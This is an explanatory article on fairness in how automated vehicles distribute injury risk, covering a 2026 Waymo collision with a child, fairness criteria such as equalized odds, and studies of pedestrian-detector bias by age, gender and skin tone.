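# Group fairness when AI systems distribute the risk of injury

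## How an AI system comes to distribute the risk of injury

Group fairness is a way of judging automated systems by how they treat groups of people who share a feature such as age band, sex, skin tone or disability. Researchers developed three families of standard tests for decisions about lending, hiring and bail. Equal error rates means that the system makes mistakes equally often in every group. Calibration means that predicted risks match actual rates in every group, so that about 10 per cent of people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent suffer the outcome. Demographic parity means that the outcome, such as a loan or an injury, occurs at the same rate in every group.

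Some AI systems change who is likely to get hurt. Hospitals, for example, can use scores to rank patients for scarce intensive-care beds. The clearest case is the automated vehicle, whose software has to detect people, predict where they will go and decide when to slow down for them. Such a vehicle distributes injury risk, which is the probability that a person suffers an injury multiplied by the severity of that injury, over a stated period or encounter. Suppose one crossing of a road carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and the injury would score 0.4 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. The injury risk of that crossing is 0.4 in a million. A person's total risk also depends on their exposure, which is how much time they spend, or how many encounters they have, where the system could hurt them. Someone who crosses that road twice a day runs about 730 times the risk of a single crossing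 over a year.

### One encounter with a pedestrian

On 23 January 2026 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling empty at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

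Between the girl's appearance and the impact, the car's software had to do four things. The first was perception, which turns the output of the sensors into a list of objects. Perception can miss a person or raise a false alarm, which is a detection or braking action where no person was in danger. The miss rate is the share of people present whom a detector fails to detect. Engineers can reduce misses by setting a detector to report people on weaker evidence, but this adds false alarms. A car that brakes for shadows delays its passengers and risks a collision from behind. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV.

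The system then predicts how people will move. Most methods extrapolate from a person's past positions. *Comparison of Pedestrian Prediction Models from Trajectory and Appearance Data* (2023) points out that this works badly at the moment that matters most, when somebody standing still sets off into the road, because the new motion takes time to show up in the track. If the software instead treated everyone on the kerb as about to step out, the car would make very little progress.

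The software can use the predicted movement to estimate how likely a collision is and how much harm it would do. Not every planner does this explicitly, but *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one that does, and its code is published. It is a research system, and its formulas are not Waymo's. A neural network predicts the most likely path for each road user, with a spread of probability around it. The planner compares that spread with the car's planned positions to calculate a collision probability, *p*. A severity model estimates how badly a person would be hurt in a given impact and expresses this as a harm value, *H*, between 0 and 1. The planner then calculates risk as *p* × *H*.

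The main input to *H* is the sudden change of speed that the collision forces on each party. For a pedestrian who is moving slowly compared with the car, it comes to roughly

Δv = M / (m + M) × v,

where *m* is the pedestrian's mass, *M* the car's mass and *v* the car's speed. Take a car of 2,200 kg and a child of 30 kg. At 6 mph the child's speed changes by 5.9 mph and the car's by less than 0.1 mph, which is the whole physical inequality of the street in one line. For an adult of 80 kg the figure is 5.8 mph, so mass barely separates adult from child. An S-shaped curve, fitted to US crash records, then converts the change of speed into a probability of serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of the model on purpose.

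In the last step, the planner chooses a manoeuvre. It generates many candidate paths, scores each by a weighted sum of risk, travel time and comfort, follows the one with the lowest score for one time step, and then repeats the process. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless every path exceeds it. That maximum cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move.

In Santa Monica, the car braked hard. Waymo says it was travelling at under 6 mph on contact, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But the comparison comes from Waymo's own model and starts from the situation the car was already in. The US vehicle-safety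 regulator, NHTSA, is also looking at what came before. Its notice opening the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. When the software chooses a speed beside a row of stopped cars, it is already making a choice about injury risk, before any particular child comes into view.

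### Four routes to unequal risk

One group can face more injury risk than another because detectors miss its members more often, because software predicts their movements less accurately, because a planner choosing between manoeuvres selects ones that put them at greater risk, or because they live and walk where the vehicles operate.

Researchers have studied detection most. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li and Chen, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults. Late detection is also dangerous, because a car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres a second and a half-second delay uses up nearly four metres of braking room. Some of children's disadvantage comes from their height rather than the software, since a parked car that hides a child may leave an adult's head and shoulders in view. For disabled people, part of the concern is software design. *Addressing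 Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, argues that developers build a picture of "normal" appearance and movement into the software and treat disabled people as "edge cases". This is an argument about how developers work, not a measurement, but it applies to predicting movement as much as to detection.

Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems*, tested two leading models for predicting pedestrians' movement, BiTraP and SGNet, on street video from Toronto, from Tokyo and from a mostly Ukrainian collection. The models used half a second of a pedestrian's movement to forecast the next second and a half. On the Toronto video, the mean squared error for children was 217 per cent higher than for adults with the basic version of BiTraP, and 254 per cent higher with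 SGNet. Because the errors are squared, the 217 per cent gap means that forecasts for children were typically off by about 1.8 times the distance of those for adults. On the other two collections, BiTraP's mean squared error was about 25 per cent higher for children. Errors for men and women were similar.

The result for children is weaker than those percentages suggest. Children make up 0.9 per cent of the pedestrians in the Toronto data, or about 17 children, and the gap was often not statistically significant. In the Ukrainian collection, one version of BiTraP did worst on adults. The shortage of data is also a plausible cause of the poorer predictions for children, since a model can learn little about how children move from 17 of them. The evidence on older people is firmer. Both models predicted them less well than other adults in Toronto and Tokyo, by margins far too large to be due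 to chance. In the Ukrainian collection, predictions were better for older people than for other adults, which Xu and Wang attribute mainly to noise.

Trade-offs between manoeuvres shift risk even when detection and prediction are perfect. Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk, one that ignored risk, and their own, which spreads risk across everybody. The car's risk was similar under the selfish planner and theirs, but pedestrians and cyclists faced markedly higher risks under the selfish one. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, found something similar in 683 simulated scenarios. When the planner counted other people's risk as well as the car's, the car took on 7 to 9 per cent more risk and each other road user's risk fell by 8 to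 22 per cent. The simulated road users in both studies followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the percentages are best read as illustrations. Both studies also compare people inside the car with people outside it, so age or disability enters indirectly, wherever one group walks more and rides less.

Where a company deploys its vehicles determines who is exposed to them. Waymo lists 56.5 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 38.8 million in San Francisco, 25.5 million in Los Angeles and 6.3 million in Austin. People who never visit a city with robotaxis have no exposure. Waymo also reports 92 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, so residents of these cities are safer if robotaxis replace human drivers, but carry some extra risk if robotaxis add to the traffic. The company gives the reduction as 48 crashes,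 which implies that about 52 were expected and 4 happened. Four crashes are too few to show how the safety gain is divided by age, sex and skin tone.

### Liu's account of structural discrimination

All of these routes can operate without a programmer who intends harm. The legal scholar Liu (2018) builds a theory on this point in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, starting from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Unlike the bystander, a car's manufacturer and its passenger have a stake in the outcome, since one wants to sell cars and the other is riding in one. Liu argues that they therefore change the question from how to do the least harm to which pedestrian would do the passenger the least harm. He borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which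 a car that protected its occupants by steering toward the lightest object would steer toward children.

The more original part of the theory concerns repetition. Human drivers respond to emergencies in different ways, whereas a fleet running the same code makes the same choice each time the same situation arises. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. That is at least defensible as a single choice, but as a fleet's policy it consistently penalises people for wearing helmets. Liu adds that the code need not be identical, since learning systems with similar goals and constraints tend to converge on similar behaviour. He extends the idea to a dystopia in which companies sell protection by rank through an "immunity device", a transmitter that turns cars away from whoever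 carries it and towards somebody else.

The theory also covers who can use the street. In the 1920s the growing car industry encouraged laws against jaywalking, which moved pedestrians out of the way of cars. Liu expects automated vehicles to bring pressure for roads that exclude people altogether. This is a problem for any fairness test that counts injuries, because a group that no longer dares to use a street suffers no injuries there and so appears safe.

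Liu has no data, and much of his article is about crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit, which he acknowledges engineers expect to be rare. The point about repetition also applies to ordinary habits, such as how fast to pass a school. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that a single recall in June 2026 covered almost 4,000 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a case that fits the theory even better, in which NHTSA opened a recall query in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses. Nearly all the people who get off a school bus are children, so a fault of this kind falls on one age group even if no code mentions age. Repetition also has a benefit, because one correction can reach every car, and Liu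 grants that this may make bias in hand-written code easier to fix.

### How injury differs from a loan or a job

A loan applicant chooses to apply, learns the decision and can try another bank. The girl in Santa Monica had not applied for anything, and neither had the people of Arizona, whom Liu describes as a test-bed for the technology after their governor ordered support in 2015 for trials on public roads.

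Being refused a loan or a job does real damage, but a bank can reverse its refusal and a court can award back pay. A spinal injury is usually permanent, and time spent in jail after being denied bail can't be given back either. Serious injuries are also rare, so researchers would have to wait for many people to be hurt before they could compare groups. This is a large part of why they test detectors on photographs.

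Standard fairness tests rely on records like a lender's files, each of which holds a person's name, score, decision and eventual outcome. A planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues repeatedly chooses one path from many rather than making decisions about named people, and its calculations represent people as positions, speeds and masses. Anyone the detector misses is left out of those calculations, so an auditor needs a separate record of who was actually there to work out the miss rate.

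Slowing down beside a school benefits people on the pavement, who have no say in the weights on risk and travel time, while the passenger loses a few seconds and the company a little revenue. The car in Santa Monica had already dropped off its passenger and was empty, so all the injury risk of its trip up 24th Street fell on people outside it.

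## Equal error rates when the error is a missed person

An auditor who knows exactly who was on the street can check whether a detector misses some groups more often than others. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, devised the two standard tests for this comparison. They had decisions such as lending in mind, and parts of their tests don't apply to detecting people on a street.

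### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

The definitions use three variables. *Y* is the truth, for example 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if not. *Ŷ* is the prediction, and *A* is the applicant's group. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if *Ŷ* is independent of *A* once *Y* is fixed. With two groups, this means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

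Equalized odds requires that people who would repay a loan (*y* = 1) have the same chance of getting one in both groups, and that people who would default (*y* = 0) have the same chance in both groups of getting one by mistake. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the first condition.

For a pedestrian detector, *Y* = 1 means that a person is here, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the detector reports one, and *A* might separate children from adults. The detector draws boxes on an image, and researchers usually count a person as detected if the detector's box and a human annotator's box share more than half of the total area they cover. People the detector finds are true positives (TP) and people it misses are false negatives (FN), so

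miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN).

If 200 children appear in a set of images and the detector finds 170 of them, its miss rate for children is 15 per cent. Equal opportunity requires the same miss rate for adults. Researchers still use this criterion. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a dataset for testing face detectors, measures unfairness by how much detection rates vary between groups.

### Why false alarms drop out

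Equalized odds also requires a false-alarm rate for each group. But when a detector mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, there is no person whose age or skin tone could place the error in a group. *FACET* (2023), a collection of photographs labeled with people's apparent features, leaves false alarms out of its comparisons for this reason, and so does *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025). An auditor could assign each false alarm to the group of whoever is in the picture, but that doesn't work when the picture contains several people. It would also measure very little, since a false alarm next to a child does the child no harm.

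The false alarm rate also lacks a denominator. A lender can count the applicants who default, but there is no natural count of the places in a street scene where a detector could have wrongly drawn a box. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, therefore treat correct rejections as undefined. Li and Chen dropped false alarms for a more practical reason. They labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view, so some apparent false alarms would have been real people without a label.

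This difficulty is specific to detection. At a later stage, the software predicts whether a person on the kerb will step out, and the car may brake for someone who stays put. That false alarm involves a real person who belongs to an age group, so an auditor could apply equalized odds in full to braking decisions.

In pedestrian detection, demographic parity and equal opportunity are equivalent. They differ in lending because demographic parity compares the share of all applicants who get a loan, whereas equal opportunity compares the share among only those who would repay. Every member of a pedestrian group is, by definition, a person who is present, so *Y* = 1 for all of them and restricting the comparison to people with *Y* = 1 excludes nobody. This is why Li and Chen find that parity of detection rates and equal opportunity always give the same number. It also removes one of the main complaints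 that Hardt and colleagues make against demographic parity, that even a perfect predictor fails it when groups repay at different rates. A perfect detector finds everybody and passes both tests. Parity of injuries is a much stronger demand, because injuries also depend on exposure and on what the car does after detecting someone.

### Who pays for each error

A miss can injure the pedestrian, whereas any harm from a false alarm falls on the passengers and the drivers behind. Pathiraja and colleagues give more weight to misses because they are more likely to lead directly to a collision with a pedestrian. Being flagged is therefore good for a person on the street, so *RESFL* (2025), a method for training detectors, counts a correct detection as the favourable outcome.

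A false negative may be fatal for a pedestrian, but in criminal justice, as *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out, a false negative is good for an offender and a false positive is bad. COMPAS is a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, discusses a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among defendants in a Florida county with no later arrest, 44.9 per cent of black defendants had a "higher risk" label, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

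This makes it risky to apply lessons from bail to detecting people on the street. Long imagines officials using the same score to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. The statistics are the same as in the bail case, but the criterion that seemed to protect black defendants there would put them at a disadvantage here.

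### Moving the confidence threshold

Detectors give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues varied the threshold on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. One detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2 per cent of them at a threshold of 0 and 10.8 per cent at 0.75. Another, ALFNet, missed 7.2 per cent and 60.6 per cent at the same thresholds. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms.

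Long sets out a simple way to choose a threshold, which carries over to braking. Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that a person is in the way, that braking for nothing costs *F* and that failing to brake for a person costs *M*. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*, so braking is better when

p > F / (F + M).

If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1 per cent. Error rates by group don't appear in the formula. Long accepts different thresholds only where an error harms some groups more than others. If the same collision did twice as much harm to an older person, *M* would double and the threshold for older people would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

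Hardt and colleagues instead adjust the threshold for each group until the error rates match. This is awkward for a street detector because, to apply a special threshold for children, it would have to recognise a child in the same blurred or half-hidden images where it has low confidence that anyone is there at all.

Engineers can instead lower the threshold for everyone. Whether this makes the detector more equal depends on how they measure equality.

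| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed | 200 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Adults missed | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Gap in miss rates | 10 points | 6 points |
| Ratio of miss rates, children to adults | 2 | 4 |
| Ratio of detection rates, children to adults | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| False alarms | 50 | 400 |

At the lower threshold the detector finds 120 more children and 80 more adults. The gap in miss rates shrinks from 10 points to 6, but children, who were twice as likely as adults to be missed, are now four times as likely. The ratio of detection rates, which *RESFL* uses, still moves towards equality. Li and Chen's tests of real detectors show the same pattern. The YOLOX detector had a gap of 30 points between children and adults and a miss-rate ratio of 3.4, while their version of Cascade R-CNN had a smaller gap of 21 points but a higher ratio of 5.2.

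The miss rates themselves and the gap between them matter most when choosing a threshold or a detector. Multiplying the gap by the number of children a fleet meets gives the number of misses that would disappear if the detector found children as reliably as adults. Choosing by the ratio of miss rates would lead to the threshold of 0.5, at which the detector would miss 120 more children.

The ratio is more useful for diagnosis. A rise from 2 to 4 means that children make up a larger share of the remaining misses, so engineers should look for causes related to size or to a shortage of children in the training images. But the ratio becomes unstable when misses are rare. If the detector had missed 10 adults instead of 20 at the lower threshold, the ratio would have been 8.

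### The objection from hard cases

Some philosophers deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. In room A, 12 coins are labelled 0.75 and 8 are labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 are labelled 0.6 and 10 are labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads. The predictor wrongly predicts tails for one of those ten in room A and for four of them in room B.

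Room B contains more borderline cases, but nobody has wronged the people in it, and no better predictor is possible. A defender of a pedestrian detector could say the same about children. They are small and easily hidden, so a detector that applied the same standard of evidence to everyone would still miss more of them.

Long reaches a similar conclusion with an example about marking. A teacher's B grades are wrong 20 per cent of the time in both sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10 per cent of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, against 40 per cent in section 2. Filbert, who deserved an A in section 2 but got a B, complains that his section is disadvantaged. Long replies that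 a B was just as likely to be wrong in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there and therefore no complaint on behalf of his section. Long writes mainly about false positives but holds that analogous arguments apply to false negatives.

The marking example depends on the two sections deserving As at different rates. Detection has no such difference, since everyone in every group is present. Hedden's example is the more serious challenge because his rooms have equal numbers of heads.

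Neither argument works well for small children. Filbert's paper would be the same in section 1, but a child would have a bigger body as an adult, and the detector would be more likely to find them. The child therefore has a reason to prefer the other group. The defender might answer that the child should wish to be taller, not older, because the detector would treat a very short adult the same way. But children are short because they are young. Hedden stipulates that the rooms don't cause the labels on his coins, and says in a footnote that treatment can count as unfair in virtue of group membership when membership causes another trait that explains the treatment. In his view, unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but don't amount to it.

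The coin predictor was also the best possible one, but no pedestrian detector is. How hard a child is to detect depends partly on the camera, the training images and the model. YOLOX missed 42 per cent of the children in Li and Chen's images and Cascade R-CNN missed 27 per cent, so at least some of the "hard" cases were hard only for YOLOX. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, add that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most predictive systems judge a person using data about other people. They conclude that Hedden's example does not settle whether equal error rates are necessary for such systems. Pedestrian detectors are among these systems, because a child's chance of detection depends on how many pictures of other children the developers collected.

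Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue for equal error rates in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They hold that people with an equal claim to a benefit should have equal prospects of getting it, whatever socially important group they belong to. This principle implies equalized odds when the decision is itself the benefit and a person's true label determines their claim to it. When a system detects people on the street, detection is the benefit, and being there is enough to give a person a claim to it. They also object that Hedden's and Long's examples use groups with no social importance, such as rooms and course sections. Age groups, by contrast, are clearly socially important.

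The miss rate doesn't fit the principle perfectly, because it counts every miss equally and some are more dangerous than others. Missing a child on the pavement 60 metres away may do no harm, while missing one who steps out 5 metres ahead may be fatal. Giving dangerous misses more weight would serve the principle better.

The objection shows that a gap in miss rates doesn't prove careless engineering, since parked cars hide children from even an excellent detector. Researchers can measure how much of a gap comes from size by comparing children and adults who take up the same number of pixels and are equally visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar check for posture by repeating their tests on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall. If the gap between children and adults closed in such a comparison, sharper cameras or slower driving would help more than extra training pictures of children.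 Hedden recommends looking for remedies outside the predictor, including in how people act on its output. For example, a car that slows down beside a school gives even an unimproved detector more time to find a child.

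## Which pedestrians detectors miss

Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than adults, and at night they miss women slightly more often than men. The evidence on skin tone is mixed, and the best-known figure no longer appears in the revised version of the study it came from. These findings all concern research detectors working on images, not production cars on the road.

### Skin tone and badly placed boxes

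In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale for how readily skin burns in the sun, and treated types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Skin type was so hard to judge in small images that the same annotator gave different answers on different occasions, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. The validation images, which are not used in training, contained 387 such people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin.

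They ran eight pretrained models on these images and scored them by average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms. Recall is the share of people that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a real person. Lowering the confidence threshold increases recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall rises, and a perfect detector scores 100.

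Researchers measure the overlap between a detector's box and the annotator's as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers.

Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box has the same width and top edge but stops at the knees, 70 pixels down. The boxes share 2,800 of the 4,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.7. A loose test that requires an IoU of 0.5 counts this person as found, but a strict test that requires 0.75 counts the person as missed and the detector's box as a false alarm.

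| Average precision, mean of eight models | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test (0.5) | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| Strict test (0.75) | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Mean of ten tests from 0.5 to 0.95 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

The models found people in both groups about equally well, but they placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Under the loose test, two of the eight models scored higher for darker-skinned people. How much a badly placed box matters depends on how the car uses it. A car that brakes for anybody ahead only has to detect that somebody is there. But if the software uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate distance, it will overestimate how far away the person in the example is.

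Wilson and colleagues tested whether occlusion or time of day could explain the gap. When they removed people who were partly hidden, the gap on the strict test grew slightly, from 11.2 points to 12.5. They also compared day and night images, using a model trained on BDD100K itself. By day, the model scored 63.9 for lighter-skinned people and 58.4 for darker-skinned people on the strict test. At night, it scored 41.7 for lighter-skinned people and 53.2 for darker-skinned people, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people.

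The small sample is the main weakness of the whole study. Wilson and colleagues estimate the possible sampling error as

√(ln(k/δ) / n),

where *n* is the number of people, *k* the number of models and δ the accepted chance that the true error is larger. For one model, 100 people and a δ of 0.05, this comes to 0.17, or 17 points, which is more than even the gap on the strict test. They calculate that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so the actual error is probably smaller.

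The paper also stresses that the gap appeared across many models and training settings, and on the larger set of training images. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight models were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people. If several of those people happened to stand in places where they were hard to detect, every model would score worse on them.

Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ICON2* that average precision also depends on the size of the group. A detector might find 90 per cent of each group and also draw 20 false boxes, which count against both groups. Its precision would be 95 per cent for the 387 lighter-skinned people, with 348 correct boxes, but only 82 per cent for the 100 darker-skinned people, with 90 correct boxes, although it found both groups equally well. They correct for this by calculating precision as if every group had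 the same number of people.

Wilson and colleagues mention no such correction when they describe their metric. If they made none, the omission would have a small effect under the loose test, where false alarms must have been few, and a larger one under the strict test, where every badly placed box counts as a false alarm. Part of the 11-point gap could therefore come from how the metric is calculated.

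Another part of the gap could come from how annotators draw boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that boxes around people in BDD100K often include suitcases and umbrellas, while those in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs used to train the eight models, generally don't. When they trained one of the model designs on BDD100K instead, its gap on the strict test fell from 9.5 points to 6.3. Giving darker-skinned people more weight in training reduced the overall gap a little further.

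### Children, women and men

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, analysed published results for 33 detection methods, most of which did not use deep neural networks. He labelled the 589 people in a standard set of urban photographs as male or female and as child or adult. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times that for adults, a gap of about 4 percentage points. For the best 24 methods it was 1.4 times, a gap of about 7 points. Twenty-four of the 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the average gap was about 1 point and was not statistically significant.

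Only 7 per cent of the people, or about 41, were children. Brandão's significance test compares the methods with one another, so it shows that they tend to agree about these 41 children but gives little evidence of how they would perform on other children. He also notes that he did all the labelling himself and that the photographs were not taken from cars. He adds that a real vehicle's cameras capture the same person in many successive images, which gives it more chances to detect them, and that it may also have lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

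Brandão also gives a real example of a detector that is less equal but better for children. PCN, the method with the best overall score, missed children at 1.83 times the rate it missed adults, but it still found more of the children than the next-best method did.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, provide much stronger evidence on age. Theirs is the same study as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, under another title. They combined images from BDD100K with two European collections, one of which they split into day and night, to make four datasets with 8,311 images in all. Two annotators independently labelled people's age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors, in per cent:

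| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.89 | 41.25 | 63.20 |
| Adults | 23.75 | 18.80 | 37.72 |
| Women | 21.52 | 17.32 | 36.57 |
| Men | 20.32 | 17.24 | 33.20 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues compared the two groups for each detector on each dataset, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Only 591 of the 20,115 people whose ages they labelled were children, but that is enough to keep the sampling error of a detector's miss rate for children to roughly 4 percentage points either way, far less than the 20-point gap. The night-time figure is less certain because it comes from about 70 children, and it could be off by about 11 points.

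Li and colleagues checked whether the shortage of children had distorted the result by repeating the comparison with only 80, 60, 40 and then 20 per cent of the adults. The gap hardly changed, so the difference in group sizes isn't creating it. But they used the same 591 children each time, so the check can't show whether those children are typical.

The averages combine two different sets of detectors. Four general-purpose detectors, which also recognise cars and other objects, missed between 5 and 14 per cent of adults and between 26 and 44 per cent of children. The four designed for pedestrians missed between 34 and 45 per cent of adults and between 47 and 61 per cent of children. Both sets missed more children than adults, so that finding is solid, but the average of 43.89 per cent for children is not a good estimate of the share any particular detector would miss.

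The gender gap appears almost entirely at night. During the day, the detectors' average miss rates for women and men differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. At night, the miss rate was 3.37 points higher for women than for men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

It is unclear why the detectors miss women more often than men. An earlier version of the study attributes the gap to low contrast between people and their surroundings, but a later version finds no consistent relationship with contrast. In the later version, the miss rate was 1.3 points higher for women at low contrast and 1.6 points higher at medium contrast, but slightly higher for men at high contrast.

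### The skin-tone figure that disappeared

In August 2023 the first version of this study reported that detectors were 7.52 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave the figure as just over 7.5 per cent. The trade press repeated it, including The Engineer in *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classified the news as an "AI hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm.

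Li and Chen posted revised versions in March and April 2024. In the revised results, the detectors missed 30.15 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 29.71 per cent of darker-skinned people. The gap had shrunk to 0.44 points and changed direction.

| | August 2023 | Revised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 8 | 8 |
| Images | over 8,000 | 8,311 |
| Gap between children and adults | almost 20 points | 20.14 points |
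| Gap by skin tone | 7.52 points, against darker-skinned people | 0.44 points, against lighter-skinned people |
| Skin tone in poor light | gap against darker-skinned people grows | at night, 3.16 points against lighter-skinned people |

The public record of the versions gives their dates but no reason for the change. Both versions used the same number of detectors and at least a similar number of images, and the gap between children and adults barely changed. A general change in how the researchers ran the detectors or counted misses would probably have shifted the age results too. This suggests that only the skin-tone analysis changed. The researchers may, for example, have matched labels to people differently or included a different set of people, but neither is confirmed.

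The introduction to the revised version of Li and colleagues' *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists skin tone among the significant biases, but two sentences later it gives the skin-tone gap as only 0.44 points.

The revised figure is more believable than the original because it agrees with earlier evidence. Li and colleagues' skin-tone labels cover 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, exactly the numbers that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in the BDD100K training images. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected at an IoU of 0.5, the same threshold as Wilson and colleagues' looser test. On that test, Wilson and colleagues had found a gap of 0.6 points among different people from BDD100K. The two studies used different metrics and mostly different models, but the original gap of 7.52 points would still have been hard to reconcile with the earlier result.

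The average gap between the groups is near zero largely because the detectors' differences ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. All four general-purpose detectors missed a larger share of lighter-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of these differences were statistically significant. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed a larger share of darker-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. A company choosing a detector should look at the figures for that detector.

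In September 2025, the King's College London press release still carried the original finding, with no note of the correction. The release's explanation for the gap was that training images show more people with light skin than dark skin. That may well be true of the images, but there is no overall gap to explain in the revised results.

Researchers have passed on errors as well. Pathiraja and colleagues cite the study as showing that detectors are more likely to miss darker-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues use the revised study, but they wrongly say that Wilson and colleagues found precision 2.8 points lower for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point gap was over all lighting conditions for the model trained on BDD100K, and at night that model did better on darker-skinned people.

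### Which differences to adjust for

Comparing miss rates between groups can mislead when the groups appear in different conditions. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of people by day and 30 per cent at night, in both groups. If 20 per cent of one group's pictures and 60 per cent of the other's were taken at night, the detector will miss 14 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of night pictures. Time of day, which has nothing to do with belonging to either group, is a confounder here because it affects detection and differs between the groups in the data.

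Sudhakar and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure. For a group *a* and a suspected confounder that can take several values *e*, such as day and night, they calculate

ProxyAP(a) = Σ P(e | a) × AP(e).

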